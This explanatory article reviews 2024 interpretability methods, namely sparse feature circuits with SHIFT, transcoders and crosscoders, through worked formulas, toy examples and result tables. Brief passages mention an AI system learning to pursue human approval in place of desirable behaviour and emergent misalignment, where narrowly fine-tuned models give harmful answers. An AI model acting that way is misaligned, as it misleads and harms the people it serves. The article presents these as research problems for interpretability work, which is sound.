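# Feature-level circuits in 2024: sparse feature circuits, transcoders and crosscoders

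## Background: why circuits came to be built from features

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its designers choose the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody knows beforehand what steps the finished model will go through to reach a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reconstruct those steps. Until early 2024 it mostly described them in terms of the network's own components. Three pieces of work from that year used features instead: directions in a model's internal activity, learned by a separate small network, each of which ideally stands for one concept that a person can name. (Some papers call them latents.)

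*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), released as a preprint in March 2024, drew graphs of which features cause which outputs. In June, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) extended feature-level analysis to a part of the network that had been hard to analyse this way. On 25 October, the AI company Anthropic published a research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which described how to learn one set of features for several layers or several models. All three address whether researchers can trace a model's behaviour through parts that a person can understand.

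### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose one has to continue "The teachers near the desk". The next word should be "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The model splits the text into tokens (here, say, one per word) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has twelve layers.

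Each layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it, and writes the result back by adding it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing of its own.

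A layer has two parts. The first is its attention heads, the only part of the model that can move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, takes some of the information at the heavily weighted positions, and adds it to the current token's stream. In the example, the model makes its prediction at "desk", so attention heads have to carry the fact that the subject is plural from "teachers" to "desk".

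The other part, the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then puts each of these numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. An MLP layer might, for instance, take in a signal for "plural subject" and put out one that favours "are". With x for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step, a layer computes:

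x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Each transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, so an MLP in layer 9 can still use what an attention head wrote in layer 2, unless a component in between has written its negative. This additive structure also lets researchers split the final score into contributions from individual components, which makes transformers easier to analyze this way than their size suggests.

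### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a particular behaviour, drawn as a graph. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the idea using InceptionV1, an image classifier. The nodes of their graphs were features, which in practice often meant single neurons, and the edges were the network's weights. The researchers could read from the weights, for example, that one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

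Circuit work on language models used units larger than features. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranks the correct name, here Mary, above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name into the output. Wang and colleagues note that their definition of a circuit is coarser than that of Olah and colleagues because its nodes are model components, not features.

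The evidence for such a circuit comes from interventions, in which researchers change one internal value while the model runs and see how the output changes. An ablation removes what a component contributes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they did this by setting a component's output to zero. They note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. So they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as their grammar, and erases the information about which name is which.

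Patching instead swaps in a value from another input. In the running example, a researcher would record one head's output on "The teacher near the desk", then substitute it for the head's output when running the model on "The teachers near the desk". If this shifts the model's prediction towards "is", the head carries information about grammatical number. Researchers call the size of this shift the component's indirect effect. The technique is also called interchange interventions, causal mediation analysis or causal tracing, as Syed and colleagues (2023) note in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Patching has an advantage over using zeros or averages because the component really produces the swapped-in value on some text.

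A null result is harder to interpret, because another component may have compensated. For example, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the name to the output only when an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally do it.

By 2023 the procedure was regular enough to automate in part. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow: pick a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide what the units are, then patch until only the necessary parts remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It works backwards from the output, replacing the value on each connection with one from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions barely change, it deletes the connection.

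One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On other tasks the results depended heavily on the choice of altered prompts, and at some settings the method failed. Even so, finding a circuit no longer had to take months of manual work, though researchers still had to choose the units that made up the circuit.

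### Why heads and neurons disappointed

For the same year-completion task, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) showed that MLP layers 9 to 11 perform the comparison directly. The study found some suggestive structure in the layers' inputs and neurons but could not determine how they compare the years. A circuit graph with units as coarse as a whole MLP layer shows where a computation happens but little about what it is.

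Wang and colleagues had set the MLP layers aside. Knocking out any single one except the first did little damage, but knocking out all the MLP layers after the first together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues, who left them out of most of their 2021 analysis, called the omission a major weakness of their work.

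Most neurons make bad nodes, so opening the MLP layers and using their neurons as nodes is a poor remedy. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues had already described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no subtle feature in common. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a language model neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the history of the subject, cites a 2020 study that found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

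Neurons with several meanings make circuits especially hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

The leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to unrelated features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Olah and colleagues had observed something similar in InceptionV1. One layer after the clean car detector, the network spreads its car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

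A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in tiny networks. When each feature was active only rarely, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them.

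That is good evidence that superposition can occur, but weaker evidence that it explains the polysemantic neurons in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still classes superposition as a hypothesis. It cites work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

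If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, it also suggests a way to undo superposition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) argue that overlapping directions are useful only when most features are inactive most of the time. They conclude that each activation vector should contain only a few features, and that it should be possible to find a set of directions such that each vector can be rebuilt from a few of them. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had worked on this problem, known as sparse dictionary learning, since the 1990s.

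A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 3, and splits it up:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature writes when it is active. The number fᵢ(x), never negative and usually zero, is how active the feature is on this input. The constant vector b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. To get fᵢ(x), a standard SAE multiplies x by a second vector belonging to the feature, its encoder vector, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The encoder vector thus decides when a feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder vector decides what it contributes. Training minimises

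‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

averaged over a large body of text, where x̂ is the rebuilt vector (everything on the right of the first formula except the error). The first term penalises rebuilding errors. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

As a toy example, suppose the activation at "teachers" has three entries, x = (2.0, 3.0, 0.7), b is zero, and the dictionary holds eight features. Only two are active here, "plural noun", with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 3, and "occupation", with decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 1.

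| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × "plural noun" | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1 × "occupation" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Rebuilt vector | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Original vector x | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the activity penalty is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.09. The middle column is a small example of polysemanticity, because entry 2 rises for both plurals and occupations.

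The example also shows why a feature needs separate encoder and decoder vectors. The dot product of x with the decoder vector for "occupation" is 2.36, although the feature's activation is only 1. Most of the excess comes from "plural noun", because the two features' directions overlap. A separate encoder vector can be trained to correct for this overlap.

Training aims for few active features, but it penalizes the sum of the activations. Barez and colleagues explain that a simple count of active features almost never changes under a small adjustment, so it gives gradient-based training no useful gradient. The usual recipe also fixes every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could double the vectors above and halve the activations, cutting the penalty from 0.04 to 0.02 without changing the rebuilt vector or improving sparsity. Even with this rule, the penalty grows with activation,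 so it pulls activations below their proper values even when a feature is plainly present.

This objective is not defined in terms of concepts, so researchers find out what a feature stands for afterwards, by reading the passages on which it is most active. It was an open question whether sparse directions would be interpretable at all. The early results, in autumn 2023, were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues reported interpretable features, and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a 512-neuron layer of a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. Barez and colleagues judge that many SAE features come substantially closer than neurons to having a single meaning, and that some demonstrably influence what a model does. They also list recurrent faults, such as duplicate features and specific features that take over some of the cases a more general feature should cover.

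### What SAE features left open in early 2024

A dictionary only lists features, though, and does not show which of them a behaviour depends on. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards, have 64 features for every dimension of the activation vector. This gives 32,768 features at each of several locations in every layer. One dictionary has about as many features as the whole graph that ACDC searched in GPT-2 small had connections, and exact patching needs a separate model run for each candidate.

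Older methods for fine-grained units avoided the search by requiring researchers to state a hypothesis and collect data suited to it, which doesn't help when the mechanism is unexpected. Marks and colleagues instead estimated the indirect effects of all the features at a given location together, and kept the SAEs' errors in the graph as separate nodes.

Another difficulty is that SAEs trained separately on each layer find the same feature repeatedly, because whatever a layer writes to the residual stream tends to stay there. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model combines two features into a third. The first two are present in five successive layers and the third in the last three of them, so per-layer SAEs yield 13 features, connected mostly by arrows that show a feature persisting from one layer to the next, when three nodes would be enough. Matching the copies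 afterwards is awkward because SAE training is partly random, and two runs may divide the same information into different features. The crosscoder avoids this matching by learning a single dictionary for all the layers.

Finally, MLP layers still made circuits hard to trace. An SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Working out from the weights how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it might therefore require tracing too many neurons to be practical. Patching avoids this problem, but its results hold only for the input being studied.

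Dunefsky and colleagues use surnames to illustrate the problem. Suppose a patching experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames, located before the MLP layer, activates some feature after it. That experiment cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature is inactive in some sentences where the Polish feature is active. Averaging over many inputs obscures what mattered in any single case. They therefore replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider and sparsely active approximation of it, so that part of the answer could come from the weights alone.

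## Sparse feature circuits and SHIFT: finding the features behind a behaviour and removing the misleading ones

Pythia-70M with a full set of SAEs has about 620,000 features at each token position, so Marks and colleagues estimate indirect effects from gradients instead of patching every feature. The version they published at ICLR 2025 also covers Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters that already had a public collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope.

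### Building the graph

At every location that has an SAE, the method replaces the activation vector with its decomposition into the active features, the constant vector and the error. The decomposition equals the original vector, so the model's output stays the same. But each feature activation and each error is now a separate variable in the computation, so software can compute its gradient. These variables are the nodes of the graph.

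Without the error nodes, the graph would be simpler but would describe a slightly different model. The Pythia SAEs explain 83 to 99% of the activation variance, depending on the location, and the error nodes contain the rest. A large effect at an error node means the dictionary has missed something that matters at that location.

The method then needs pairs of inputs and a number m to explain. For the clean input "The teachers near the desk" and the patch input "The teacher near the desk", m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). With a_patch for the value of a node a on the patch input, its indirect effect is

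IE(a) = m(clean input, a set to a_patch) − m(clean input)

Attribution patching estimates this with a straight line:

IE(a) ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as a changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every node at once. The estimate is inaccurate where the relation between a and m is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, an estimate that takes more computation, uses the average of ten gradients taken at equal steps between the two values of a.

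Suppose, for example, that a "plural noun" feature at "teachers" has activation 3 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, and that m is 0 when the feature is off, rises by 2 per unit of activation up to an activation of 2, and rises by 0.5 per unit after that. On the clean input m is then 4.5, so the true indirect effect is −4.5. The gradient at 3 is 0.5, so attribution patching gives 0.5 × (0 − 3) = −1.5, a third of the true effect. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten points, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. Seven of them lie on the steep part and three on the flatter part, so the average gradient is 1.55 and the estimate is 1.55 × (0 − 3) = −4.65.

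Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate at most locations but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, so they used it throughout. It requires extra computation that grows with the depth of the model, because it cannot compute the ten gradients for two nodes together when one feeds into the other.

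They average each node's estimate over the dataset and keep the nodes whose average, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold. Edges get the same treatment. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d, the weight is

edge(u → d) ≈ (gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

where the second gradient holds all the nodes between u and d fixed, so that the edge counts only u's direct influence on d. A second threshold removes the weak edges. The researcher chooses both thresholds, and with them the size of the circuit. As with patching, the results hold only for the inputs studied.

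When a dataset has no natural pairs, the method uses zero as the patch value and estimates the effect of deleting the node. For ordinary text, it also adds up each feature's effects over all token positions, because the third word of one passage has nothing to do with the third word of another.

### What the circuits explain

The main test was subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In the easiest, the verb directly follows its subject. In the other three, the verb is inside a relative clause, separated from its subject by a relative clause, or separated from its subject by a prepositional phrase. Marks and colleagues searched for circuits on one set of sentence pairs and scored them on another.

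Their measure of faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average score, m(C) is the score when every node outside the circuit C is set to its average value, and m(∅) is the score when every node is set to its average value. If the three scores are 5, 3 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In sparse feature circuits, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 did so in Gemma. Circuits built from neurons by the same procedure needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the behaviour.

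The comparison somewhat favours the features because it counts an error node and a neuron as one node each, although an error node in Pythia is a vector of 512 numbers and a neuron is a single number. Deleting the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced performance, while deleting those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the scoring, because early nodes mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used in the search. The published faithfulness figures therefore provide little evidence about how the models first recognise a plural noun.

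A test of completeness gives better evidence that the features matter. It measures the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be close to zero if the circuit has captured the whole mechanism. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the models' performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. Doing the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The error nodes are necessary for good performance, but they cannot do the task alone.

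Because people can only label so many nodes, Marks and colleagues set the thresholds to get circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees". The algorithm these circuits suggest is plausible and quite specific, but both have a faithfulness of just 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. In both models, some features detect the number of the subject and then promote matching verb forms. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase, which helps it track the number. Both models handle prepositional phrases in largely the same way, with over 85% of the features in common.

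To test whether the nodes are understandable, Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable Pythia's features and neurons were from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE features 52.8. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, against 30.2 for the corresponding neurons. The researchers call the raters crowdworkers, but they came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this choice influenced the results and expect that a random sample of people would vary more. The raters also tended to describe features by topic and miss grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns".

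The same method can run with almost no human input. Marks and colleagues grouped passages from a large text collection by what happens inside Pythia when it predicts the next token, then computed a circuit for each group, producing thousands of circuits. One group consisted of number sequences, and its circuit combined features that increment many kinds of numbers and letters with features that copy one particular number from earlier in the text. Such examples are suggestive, but nobody labelled most of the circuits, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an open problem.

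### Removing a misleading cue

A classifier can reach the right answers in training for the wrong reason. The usual remedies need labelled examples in which the right and wrong reasons lead to different answers. SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is for cases where no such examples exist. Marks and colleagues connect it to the worry that, if approved and desirable behaviour always coincide when an AI system is trained on human approval, the data cannot determine which of them the system learns to pursue.

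The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still ablated.

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Each classifier was a linear layer on top of the language model's averaged activations, and it mostly learned to predict gender. On the test set, the Pythia classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9%.

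The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. For example, they ablated a feature active on words about women that promotes "husband" and "née", and kept one active on "RN" and "nurse". In Gemma they did not ablate features active mainly on the start-of-text marker, because no one could interpret them, though such features can have large effects.

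The table gives accuracy on whichever of the four groups a classifier handled worst. Someone tossing a coin would get about 50%.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 |
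| Oracle | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data. The skylines also use balanced data, which SHIFT is not allowed to use. They ablate the features or neurons that contribute most to predicting gender, as many as the person removed in SHIFT. The researchers had planned to run SHIFT with neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even the neuron skyline did badly, since the neurons that matter most for gender also help to identify the profession. On Pythia, removing the features chosen by a person worked better for the worst group than the feature skyline did, so the skyline is not an upper limit.

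Concept bottleneck probing, which needs neither SAEs nor a circuit, is the most serious competitor to SHIFT. It starts with 20 keywords that a person considers relevant, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". It measures how similar the model's representation of a biography is to its representation of each keyword, then trains a new classifier on only those 20 similarities.

On Gemma, this simpler method scored 86.7, against 50.0 for SHIFT without retraining. The other accuracies help to explain the gap. After ablation, the classifier's output matched gender only 51.5% of the time, so the misleading cue was practically gone, but its accuracy on profession had risen only to 76.0%. The linear layer had learned its weights on activations that included the 43 deleted features, and those weights no longer suited the activations without them. Retraining only the linear layer,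 on the same male professors and female nurses, raised accuracy on profession to 95.0% and left accuracy on gender at 52.4%, so the information about profession must have survived the ablation.

Concept bottleneck probing always trains a new classifier, so the fairer comparison is with SHIFT with retraining, which outperforms it by 6.2 points on Gemma and 21.3 on Pythia. Concept bottleneck probing also requires a person to list the concepts that should matter, whereas SHIFT requires them to recognise those that should not. The list is easy to write for nurses and professors. SHIFT should have a larger advantage in tasks where the list is harder to write, though this experiment cannot confirm that.

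Gender is also a cue that any annotator of these biographies would look for, so the experiment is a weak test of whether SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody suspects. Marks and colleagues also deliberately chose a bad case for the Gemma classifier. Many layers of Gemma worked equally well on the training distribution, so they used the balanced data, for this choice only, to pick the layer at which the original classifier generalised worst and leave the most room for improvement.

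### From debiasing method to benchmark

SHIFT's main afterlife has been as a test of SAEs. If an SAE gives gender its own features, deleting them should remove gender from a classifier and leave profession intact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this into a score:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The three terms are the accuracy on the intended task after ablation, the accuracy before ablation, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. For the original Pythia result without retraining, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. For Gemma it gives 0.30.

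To automate the human step, Karvonen and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the texts on which a feature is most active and rate the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. After they adjusted the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, the model's agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss real connections. But using its ratings made little difference to the ranking of SAEs, as scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.81.

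They also found that SHIFT could work with far fewer SAEs. The original Pythia experiment used 16 SAEs spread over the model, and in their replication this set-up raised accuracy on profession from 59% to 88%. A single SAE of a newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, reached 90%. Their Gemma classifiers, however, relied mostly on profession, so they had to remove profession features to classify gender more accurately. How much a classifier relied on a misleading cue varied with training settings such as batch size and learning rate.

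*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the score part of a larger test suite, comparing more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Its spurious correlation removal score uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For the product categories, the misleading cue is the tone of the review. The main results ablate 20 features. The benchmark picks features without a human or language model judge, using their effect on a second classifier trained to predict the cue. This requires labels for the cue, which SHIFT was designed to do without. A good score therefore indicates that an SAE concentrates a cue such as gender in a few features, but not whether a person could have found those features unaided.

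On Gemma-2-2B, the standard ReLU SAE, which the original Pythia experiments used, scored lowest. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in one hierarchy, scored highest. For most types, larger dictionaries scored worse. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary splits a concept over many narrow features, or that a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one, so deleting 20 features leaves much of the concept behind. Larger dictionaries usually reconstructed activations better, which is what SAE developers had mostly tried to optimise.

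Later papers, including *AbsTopK* (2025), have used the score to compare ways of training SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined eight SAEs for Pythia-70M. Training each SAE on the errors left by its predecessors gave the best results, but the scores for the four profession pairs were still low, from 0.013 to 0.066 with 20 features ablated. Combining SAEs that differed only in their random starting values scored lower, perhaps because the ensemble then contains more near-copies of each gender feature than the test ablates. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tied each feature's encoder vector more closely to its decoder vector. This raised scores on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity, but on Gemma the standard method scored slightly higher when few features were active.

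Whether SAEs are a good tool for editing models depends on the alternative. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that concepts can be removed more selectively with SAEs than with the base model's own neurons, which is consistent with the neuron skyline's failure. The model's learned structure also matters, since SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B scored far lower on spurious correlation removal in SAEBench. But SAEBench also reports that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks. Where labels for the unwanted concept exist, researchers can use established methods to erase it directly from the activations. SHIFT is distinctive because it can be used without such labels, but most of the evidence for it in that setting is still the experiment with nurses and professors.

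Casademunt and colleagues extended that evidence in 2025 with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning. This method removes unwanted directions from a language model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model learns its new task without them. They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold with no change to the training data. Some of the directions were SAE features, and others came from principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that needs no SAE.

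## Crosscoders: one set of features for several layers or models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in several activation vectors at once and rebuilds all of them from one set of features. The vectors can come from different layers of a model, or from different models running on the same text. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked readers to treat their October 2024 note on crosscoders as preliminary, like results shown at a lab meeting. Much of what researchers know about the method's reliability comes from later work.

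### Why layers might share features

One reason is that separate SAEs repeat a persistent feature at every layer, which is how three features became 13 in the note's example, while a crosscoder can include it just once. This could shorten circuits considerably. A researcher who finds that a feature in layer 10 depends on one that arose in layer 1 could trace it straight back to layer 1, without going through a copy in each of the eight layers between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this causal description probably differs from what happens in the model, where the signal still has to travel through those layers.

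The other reason is cross-layer superposition, the possibility that neighbouring layers compute a feature jointly. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so two adjacent layers work almost in parallel, reading nearly the same vector and adding their outputs together. If a feature takes one step to compute and the model has spare layers, training may well split that step between two MLPs. A dictionary for either layer alone would then capture only part of the feature.

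### The formulas and the choice of penalty

Let xˡ be the activation vector at layer l (the superscript is a label, not a power). Each feature i has one activation fᵢ, but a separate encoder vector eᵢˡ and decoder vector vᵢˡ for every layer:

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ eᵢˡ · xˡ + cᵢ)

x̂ˡ = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢˡ + bˡ

loss = Σₗ ‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖vᵢˡ‖)

The encoder sums contributions from all the layers, and the decoder reconstructs each layer from the same feature activations. A crosscoder can also compare models instead of layers, with l indexing the models.

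An ordinary SAE usually fixes its decoder vectors at length 1. A crosscoder leaves the lengths free, because a feature that matters in layer 3 and hardly at all in layer 9 should have a long vector for one and a short vector for the other. The penalty therefore multiplies each activation by the sum of the feature's decoder lengths. An obvious alternative is to join a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and use its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. The difference looks technical but decides whether the crosscoder finds features that belong to only one model. Here is what each penalty charges, before multiplying by λ, when every active feature has activation 1:

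| How the crosscoder represents a concept | Decoder lengths in models A and B | Sum of lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| A separate feature for each model | 1 and 0, 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One feature, weak in B | 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| One feature, absent from B | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

The joint length penalizes sharing a feature less than splitting it, and a weak trace in model B adds almost nothing to the penalty. The sum penalizes sharing and splitting equally, and removing the weak trace reduces the penalty by 0.1. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum throughout because it brings out features specific to one layer or model and keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They acknowledge that the joint length gives a better trade-off between rebuilding error and the number of active features.

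Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both penalties on Pythia-1.4B, comparing layer 12 with layer 16 and an earlier training checkpoint with the final one. They called a feature exclusive if one side had more than 90% of its total decoder length. The penalty on the sum of lengths produced exclusive features in both comparisons, while the penalty on the joint length produced none. The number of exclusive features depended heavily on λ. In the comparison of layers, it fell from 28% of features at the lowest setting to about 1% at the highest, perhaps because a crosscoder limited to few active features uses them for what both sides have in common. One therefore can't learn much about two models from a count of exclusive features without also knowing the training settings.

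### Eighteen layers at once

To test whether layers share structure, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. However, it used compute less efficiently, because each feature needs an encoder and a decoder vector for every layer. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

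The crosscoder did far better than the SAEs on a measure suited to circuits, the number of active features needed to describe the whole model at a given level of error. This is partly because a feature present in all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs, but crosscoders are designed to remove those duplicates.

Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. This fits cross-layer superposition, but the same pattern would appear if one layer created a feature and the next amplified it. More surprisingly, a feature's decoder vectors changed direction substantially across layers, even where the feature stayed strong, though they remained much more alike than chance would predict. The residual stream would carry an unmodified feature forward in the same direction, so something must be rewriting these features between layers. A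 further experiment, with a crosscoder covering the input and output of an MLP layer, suggests that MLPs take in many features along one direction and output them along another.

The note offers only anecdotal evidence that people can interpret crosscoder features about as well as SAE features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports more systematic results. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and a GPT-4o judge used it to pick out 10 strongly activating examples mixed with 15 random ones. Mean sensitivity and specificity were at least 88% for every crosscoder. The test is fairly lenient because an explanation that fits a feature's strongest activations may miss the weaker ones.

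An ordinary crosscoder is awkward for tracing causes, because a feature's activation can depend on layers later than the one it helps to rebuild. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a version whose features read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. It needed three to four times as many features to match the ordinary crosscoder, but seemed promising for circuits. Another variant was an early cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs.

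### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Lindsey and colleagues hope that safety researchers could review models the way programmers review a new version of a program, by reading what has changed. They call this model diffing. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, uses much less computing power than the original training, so it may change only a small part of the model.

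For each feature, the method compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

relative decoder norm = ‖v_B‖ / (‖v_A‖ + ‖v_B‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 suggests that only one does. If the length is 0.1 in the base model (A) and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model (B), the value is 0.95.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Some features exclusive to the base model represented conversations with an assistant that behaves unlike Claude. Lindsey and colleagues said that they had cherry-picked these examples and that most exclusive features were not easy to interpret. The models also differed in a few thousand shared features,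 for which their decoder vectors had little or even negative correlation. This may mean that fine-tuning put an existing concept to a new use.

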